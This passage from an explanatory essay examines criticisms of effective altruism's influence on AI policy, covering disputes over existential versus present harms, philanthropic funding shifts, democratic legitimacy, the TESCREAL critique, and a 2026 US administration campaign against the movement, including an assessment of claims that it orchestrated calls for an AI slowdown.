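They do find four real differences. People worried about extinction think continued development is fairly likely to produce AI that nobody can control, while their critics consider the chance negligible. The first group tends to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas the critics give priority to people who are already badly off. The two groups come from different academic traditions and have often had little contact, so they can misunderstand each other. Finally, the critics believe developers can do something even about social problems, while people worried about extinction doubt that developers can solve even the technical ones. Evidence might eventually settle whether people can control advanced AI, but not whose interests should come first.

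### Audits, transparency and liability

Defenders' best practical reply is that both groups want many of the same rules. An independent auditor with access to a model can test whether it helps people make weapons and whether it treats job applicants fairly. If developers have to disclose their training data and report accidents, researchers can look for stolen artwork as well as dangerous biology. Companies that are liable for harm from their products have a reason to prevent wrongful arrests as well as catastrophes. Bristow and colleagues cite joint appeals to include general-purpose AI in the EU's AI law, to restrict faked sexual images and to protect independent researchers who test models.

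People concerned about extinction and people concerned about present harms agree only in part. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate but use far too little computing power to fall under rules for the largest models. People who fear engineered pandemics may want to keep powerful models in a few secure companies, but many ethics researchers oppose that concentration of power. Staff time is also limited, so an inspectorate of 20 people would have to decide how many should examine hiring software.

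Some defenders would add that if AI might kill everyone, that risk ought to take some attention from smaller harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". That contrast assumes that extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute.

### Has AI displaced global poverty?

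Some effective altruists have a similar complaint about their own movement, which began with a focus on poverty and now devotes much of its work to AI. Peter Singer sympathizes with them. He co-wrote an article in 2013 arguing for more work on preventing extinction, but in a 2021 column, "The Hinge of History", he warned that judging everything by its effect on humanity's survival can make present suffering seem almost insignificant and nearly any action seem justified.

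The claim that concern about extinction displaces other work is more plausible for global health than for AI ethics, because one funder, Coefficient Giving, funds both global health and work on AI risks. It has recently spent more than $100 million a year on AI risks. If bed net programs could use that much money and still save a life for about every $4,000, they would save about 25,000 people a year. Anyone who defends the AI grants as the best use of the money has to believe that they do more good than that.

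AI has not received most of the money, though. The AI grants reported up to late 2025 add up to roughly $475 million, at most about 12% of the more than $4 billion that Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes by then. GiveWell, which still recommends charities for the world's poorest people, directed around $400 million from all its donors in 2024 alone. Coefficient Giving did reduce its support for GiveWell's recommendations, from $350 million for 2022 to a planned $300 million in total over the next three years. But its assets had shrunk with Facebook's share price by then, so the growth of its AI work may not have been the reason.

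The shift is clearer in careers and advice than in grants. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. A graduate who asks it how to do the most good is now much more likely to hear about AI than about malaria. Most people can work on only one of these causes at a time, though they can donate to both.

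## Who gave effective altruists the authority to decide?

People are free to devote their own careers and donations to AI rather than malaria. But successful work on AI policy changes what companies may build and what governments prepare for, so it affects many people who had no part in the choice. Effective altruists have paid for policy staff in Washington, advised government institutes and sat on OpenAI's board, and no one elected them to do any of this. Critics inside the movement, on the left and in the Trump administration have objected, although they disagree about what effective altruists want to do with their influence.

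### Whose values define a catastrophe?

Two people who worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre CSER, wrote "Democratising Risk" (2021). They agreed that scholars should study global catastrophes, but objected that a small, like-minded group had built the subject around its own moral outlook. This "techno-utopian approach", as they called it, combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and the view that the best future is the one with the most total welfare. Cremer and Kemp thought this outlook far from representative of humanity, whose survival was at stake.

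The outlook affects even the definition of existential risk, which depends on what counts as humanity's potential. In a 2013 classification, Bostrom counted never reaching technological maturity, which he called "permanent stagnation", as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Yet many people would call it a triumph if ten billion people at a time lived in peace and comfort on Earth for a million years, even if humanity never settled space or created digital minds. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, that world would contain one ten-billionth of the lives humanity could otherwise expect.

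The same values also influence the remedies. Someone who thinks staying on Earth forever would be a catastrophe can't accept permanently giving up the most powerful technologies. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field paid too little attention to not building dangerous technologies, and too much to drastic measures like the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed. They also feared that governments that heard constant warnings of extinction would take emergency powers and keep them.

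In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that researchers should separate the study of human extinction from the ethics of what sort of future is best. They also wanted the field to use established methods of risk assessment, include a wider range of people, and let the public deliberate over its policy proposals. In an accompanying EA Forum post, Cremer asked the movement to break up its large funders, publish how they make decisions, protect whistle-blowers and give ordinary members some control over grants. She wrote that scholars had privately worried they would lose funding if they criticised the movement's central figures. FTX collapsed less than a year later. Protection for whistle-blowers might have exposed the fraud sooner, though nobody can show that it would have.

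The objection is strongest against priorities that depend on the distant future, because the case for protecting people alive today doesn't depend on techno-utopian values. Even when the aim is to protect people alive today, people can reasonably disagree about how much medical progress or privacy to give up for a slightly lower risk.

Longtermists reply that future people can't vote and elections tend to favour the short term, so somebody has to speak for them. But future people did not appoint effective altruists either, and they can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong. Effective altruists have good reason to argue publicly on behalf of future people, but they should still accept the result if they lose.

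### Private money and public priorities

Political theorists have a related objection to the donors. Critics had long complained that poverty charities treat the symptoms of bad institutions, and argued that donors should pay for political reform instead. In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, Lechterman (2020) argued that this complaint was stronger than effective altruists realised. For example, free health services from abroad can reduce the pressure on a government to provide its own. GiveWell considered this danger for its top malaria charity in 2016 and reported that it had "little sense of how important a concern this is".

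But Lechterman also warned the critics that the change they wanted had risks of its own. Trials can show whether bed nets save lives, but they can rarely test reforms of a constitution or a tax system, so donors who insist on measurable results will tend to choose superficial reforms. And when the rich spend more on advocacy, poorer people find it harder to be heard. Donors worried about this can go back to bed nets when they give to the poor, but donors to AI safety have no such alternative, because nearly everything they pay for is research, advocacy or policy work.

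The political theorist Rob Reich argued more broadly in *Just Giving* (2018) that the US tax deduction for charitable gifts gives the largest subsidies to the people who already have the most influence. Someone taxed at 35% who deducts a $100 gift pays $35 less tax, while someone taxed at 12% saves $12. Reich preferred a flat tax credit with a cap. Emma Saunders-Hastings argued in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even generous gifts can put recipients under the donor's power, and she favoured limits on how much control donors keep.

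Reich also defended foundations with an argument that suits AI safety rather well. Companies avoid research that may never be profitable, and politicians avoid projects that outlast their terms, so a foundation can do good by trying what neither will. The public can then decide whether to adopt what works. By this standard, it was reasonable for donors to pay for METR's first tests of AI agents, which governments could use or ignore. Paying the salaries of people in government offices is harder to defend, because those people help make the decision that was meant to be left to the public.

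In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued more harshly that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Effective altruism is an odd choice for someone who only wants to hoard wealth, since it asks people to give away much of their income. But large gifts do not answer the objection, because a billionaire who gives away a fortune and chooses every recipient still has a great deal of power.

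Defenders can point out that the other side also has rich donors. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. If only the donors who favor caution on AI held back, investors would gain influence and the public would not, so a limit on political spending would have to apply to both sides.

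### Is safety a disguise?

These objections would hold even if effective altruists were completely open about their aims. In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) argues that they are not. She calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" that its leaders and funders use to make radical technologies look like an extension of foreign aid.

Her account starts with the Extropians, libertarian transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s whose enthusiasm for technology had become an embarrassment. In a 2002 strategy document, the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to win more public support by accepting a role for government and concentrating on making new technologies safe and fairly distributed. The Singularity Institute was by then telling donors that creating superintelligence was the most effective known way to do the greatest good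 for the most people. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey used similar arithmetic to argue that helping to end ageing would save more lives than anything else, since over 100,000 people die each day of causes that hardly ever kill the young.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" shifted the emphasis from speeding up technology to surviving it. Gleiberman calls this inoculation, because people who admit an idea's dangers in advance make the idea harder to attack. In her view, longtermism kept the old agenda of space settlement, superintelligence and human enhancement and changed only the justification.

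The documents support much of this. Transhumanists were appealing to the idea of the most good per dollar years before anyone used the name "effective altruism". In 2006, three years before he co-founded Giving What We Can, Toby Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom arguing that much opposition to enhancing human intelligence is only a bias toward the status quo. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also assumes that humanity should eventually obtain the technologies he fears.

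The documents are weaker evidence about motives. Hughes's advice shows that one transhumanist saw safety as good publicity, but it does not show that other people's fears were insincere. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had once wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible and had come to see this as a terrible mistake. The record would look much the same if he had only pretended to change his mind, but then he would probably not try to stop the technology once it was close. MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt, which a front organisation for superintelligence would be unlikely to do. Yudkowsky remains a transhumanist, since he still hopes that people will enhance human intelligence, but he says so openly.

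Other members went on to build AI, which fits the thesis better. But the movement's spending does not fit the claim that its work on poverty is mainly a cover for technology, since Coefficient Giving has spent far more on its other causes than on AI. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering and 35% into long-term causes. Gleiberman could answer that she is describing the leaders, whose plans ordinary members may not share. That is possible, but the leaders' largest funder also pays for the bed nets.

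### Seven movements under one name

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superintelligence will soon transform the world), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists look forward to people spreading through space and merging with machines. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share people and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and together explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence.

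Critics who link transhumanism to eugenics have some historical evidence. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom included among those risks the possibility that less talented people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant. He apologised in 2023 for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

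But an idea's origins do not determine how people use it now. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were also leading eugenicists, yet a hospital that uses their methods to test a drug is not practising eugenics. To show that effective altruism is a form of eugenics, a critic would have to show that effective altruists today believe or do what is objectionable in eugenics, such as ranking people by worth or controlling who has children.

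The best evidence of this kind is a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. He suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries have more influence on the long-term future. This does rank lives, though by their consequences and not by ancestry, and it shows how easily longtermist reasoning can favour people who are already powerful. It also conflicts with the movement's founding principle that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's. Effective altruists have mostly followed that principle in their giving, since the health charities they support work mainly in the world's poorest countries.

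Several of those accused have rejected the label. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Ozy Brennan wrote in *Asterisk*, a magazine linked to effective altruism, that people who use the acronym treat separate philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. James Hughes, whose strategy document Gleiberman cites as evidence, co-wrote a reply that called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory about groups whose beliefs contradict each other.

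The label also covers people who want opposite policies. Critics have applied it to the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible and considers slowing it down deadly, and to Yudkowsky, who would ban it. The label is therefore a poor guide to which laws someone wants. Gebru and Torres reply that both camps treat superintelligence as the great event of history and overlook people whom ordinary software already harms. They want developers to build AI systems for defined purposes and test them accordingly, as engineers do with other products. This proposal does not depend on the history of eugenics.

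### The campaign of autumn 2026

Trump's officials accuse effective altruists of trying to stop AI. In September 2026, after Amodei and other executives had called for slower AI development, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the dispute then turned to effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described groups linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could weaken the United States against other countries.

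Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The news site Axios later obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump and framed as opposition research on the movement. The memo called the movement's ideology globalist and sectarian, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), and accused members of preferring "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

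The remark about shrimp exaggerates a real project. Hundreds of billions of shrimp die on farms each year, and some effective altruists pay for less painful slaughter. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, has tried to estimate how intense different animals' experiences can be. The blogger DataRepublican used its figures to claim that 32 shrimp have the same moral weight as one person, but acknowledged that the researchers do not present the figures as ratios of absolute worth. Many people find such comparisons repugnant, but wanting shrimp to die less painfully does not mean choosing them over anyone's family.

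The attack may have had motives besides national security. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control, and Singer suggests that this may be why the company became a target. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics saw the campaign as a distraction from growing public worry about AI. Officials may also sincerely fear losing to China. These motives are compatible, and none of them shows whether the charges are true.

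### Links and orchestration

Some of the administration's supporters went further and claimed that effective altruists had arranged the calls for a slowdown. They focused on Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September with a warning that was viewed about 170 million times. DataRepublican described how conservative writers traced the money behind groups that had supported such warnings, and announced her own map of the movement's network. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" that used the Hugging Face attack, an open letter by AI employees and Coxon's resignation to win support for a mandatory slowdown.

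The table sets out the main evidence that The Stanford Review offers, and what it would take to prove the stronger claim.

| Reported link | What critics infer | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-profits whose leaders or funders have ties to the movement supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Effective altruists arranged the employees' protest | That the 1,300 signatories did not mean what they signed |
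| Staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack had worked for, or taken grants from, the movement's organisations | Their report was part of a campaign | That donors influenced the report, or that it was wrong |
| *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and two known critics of rapid AI development were among the first to share it | The movement ran a planned media campaign | That anyone told Coxon to resign, or that Amodei timed his essay to follow |
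| Anthropic gave to two members of Congress who introduced AI bills within days of the attack becoming public | The company bought support | That the donations changed either bill |

Coxon evidently prepared his announcement with journalists, and probably with some allies, as people who resign in protest often do. Open letters also need organisers, and this one named the two groups that had helped. Such coordination is ordinary politics, and it was partly public. But nobody could have planned the whole sequence of events from the start, as some claim one network did, because it began with an attack that OpenAI's own researchers failed to notice. OpenAI also confirmed the attack, although it had good reason to play it down.

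Funding links are weak evidence of coordination in a field this small. If 70% of AI safety organisations had taken money from the same donors, and three organisations spoke out without consulting each other, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them had such a link. Finding one therefore barely helps distinguish a conspiracy from a coincidence. The same method can connect The Stanford Review to the movement's early history, because Peter Thiel co-founded the publication in 1987 and later gave more than a million dollars to Yudkowsky's institute.

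Readers still need to know about these links to judge an investigator's independence, just as they need to know when a critic of regulation invests in AI. Researchers who played down their connection to effective altruism made later accusations of secrecy easier to believe. The published accusations include no messages in which a funder told grantees when to publish, and no payments made on condition that someone resign, either of which would be real evidence of orchestration.

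### The replies

Peter Singer answered that the administration had misunderstood a movement that tries to save lives, reduce suffering and prevent catastrophes. The memo called him an important intellectual precursor and brought up his most controversial opinions on other subjects, without showing that they had influenced the movement. Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected to how much attention some effective altruists give to extinction. He still wants governments to control AI, because it could do enormous harm without killing everyone. He thinks Trump's decision to make the subject partisan will prevent the global cooperation this requires.

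This is a good answer to the charge that the movement is sinister, but it doesn't address the question of authority, because good intentions don't entitle anyone to decide for others. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post in Singer's newsletter, cites a finding by *The Economist* that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support them, but popularity doesn't confer that right either.

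Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. He said the scrutiny was a chance for it to be more open. He also denied that effective altruism is the same as AI safety, since global health has received much more of the movement's money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was an advantage that the movement has no leader or spokesperson.

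Effective altruism has no leader, which is a fair reply to people who call it a cult. But it also means nobody can answer for the movement's mistakes, and its largest funders remain powerful whether or not they hold a title. Robinson's organisation supports effective altruists without directing them, so he can promise to explain the movement better, but not that a donor or an AI company will change what it does.

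*The Economist* took the question of power more seriously. Its October editorial, carried by Hindustan Times, found it "too crude" to call the movement undemocratic, dangerous or cultish, and praised its members for foreseeing how fast AI would advance. But it warned that people who claim to act for billions, or for trillions not yet born, can come to disregard a neighbour's rights and opinions. The magazine feared that controlling AI would give effective altruists great power, and that many of those in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with it. It added that a small group of people could pursue one fatally wrong goal, just as effective altruists worry a machine will.

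Effective altruists know about this danger, and Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups is an attempt to prevent it. But someone can recognise the problem in general and still trust their own company more than its rivals, as the founders of Anthropic did.

### What the critics share

Gleiberman thinks the movement uses safety as a cover for promoting advanced technology, while officials think it uses safety as a cover for stifling AI. Each describes a real part of the movement, since people with ties to effective altruism helped found two of the leading AI companies and others are campaigning to close those companies down. A movement that includes both groups is unlikely to have a single hidden plan.

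The critics object to rule by a few for similar reasons. Cremer and Kemp complained that a small minority had defined the catastrophe and chosen the remedies. According to ABC Color, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Leninism. He argued that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and restricts everyone else for their own good. DataRepublican cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who warned against people who think they can calculate the future and order others accordingly.

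DataRepublican concludes that nobody can meaningfully calculate the value of the future. If so, nobody can calculate that building superintelligence is worth the risk either. She also imagines research with a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1% chance of releasing a virus that kills ten million people, and says that many conservatives would refuse to allow it. Their objection, that a few scientists would be gambling with everyone's lives, also applies to the companies that build AI, whose executives have said publicly that AI might be catastrophic.

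Trump has a better claim to authority than any donor or executive because Americans elected him, but that does not mean they agreed to this policy. In an Ipsos poll that Singer cites, published in March 2026, 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down.

The easiest remedy would be for researchers, witnesses and organisers of open letters, and their opponents, to name their main funders. This would answer the charge of secrecy but leave the donors as powerful as before. Public research money would reduce that power, as would Cremer's proposal to let more people decide on grants. But a government that pays for research can also favour conclusions it likes, so researchers would be safest with several independent funders.

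A citizens' assembly would deal more directly with the question of whose values count. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens whether to relax its ban on abortion. After hearing from experts and campaigners, they recommended a change, and 66% of voters approved repeal in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress, with researchers supplying estimates and explaining how uncertain they are. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results, though Anthropic had chosen the question and was not bound by the results.

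The answer would bind no one unless a legislature put it into law and gave an agency the power to inspect companies and stop them. Donors and executives could still testify, but they could no longer decide alone. This would answer the objection that officials and scholars share, provided that the administration obeyed the law even if it slowed AI down and effective altruists accepted it even if it let AI continue.

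The second condition is difficult for anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone, because most of the people at risk would have had no vote. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. An American law could give Americans a say in what their companies build, but only an international agreement could begin to do the same for everyone else.
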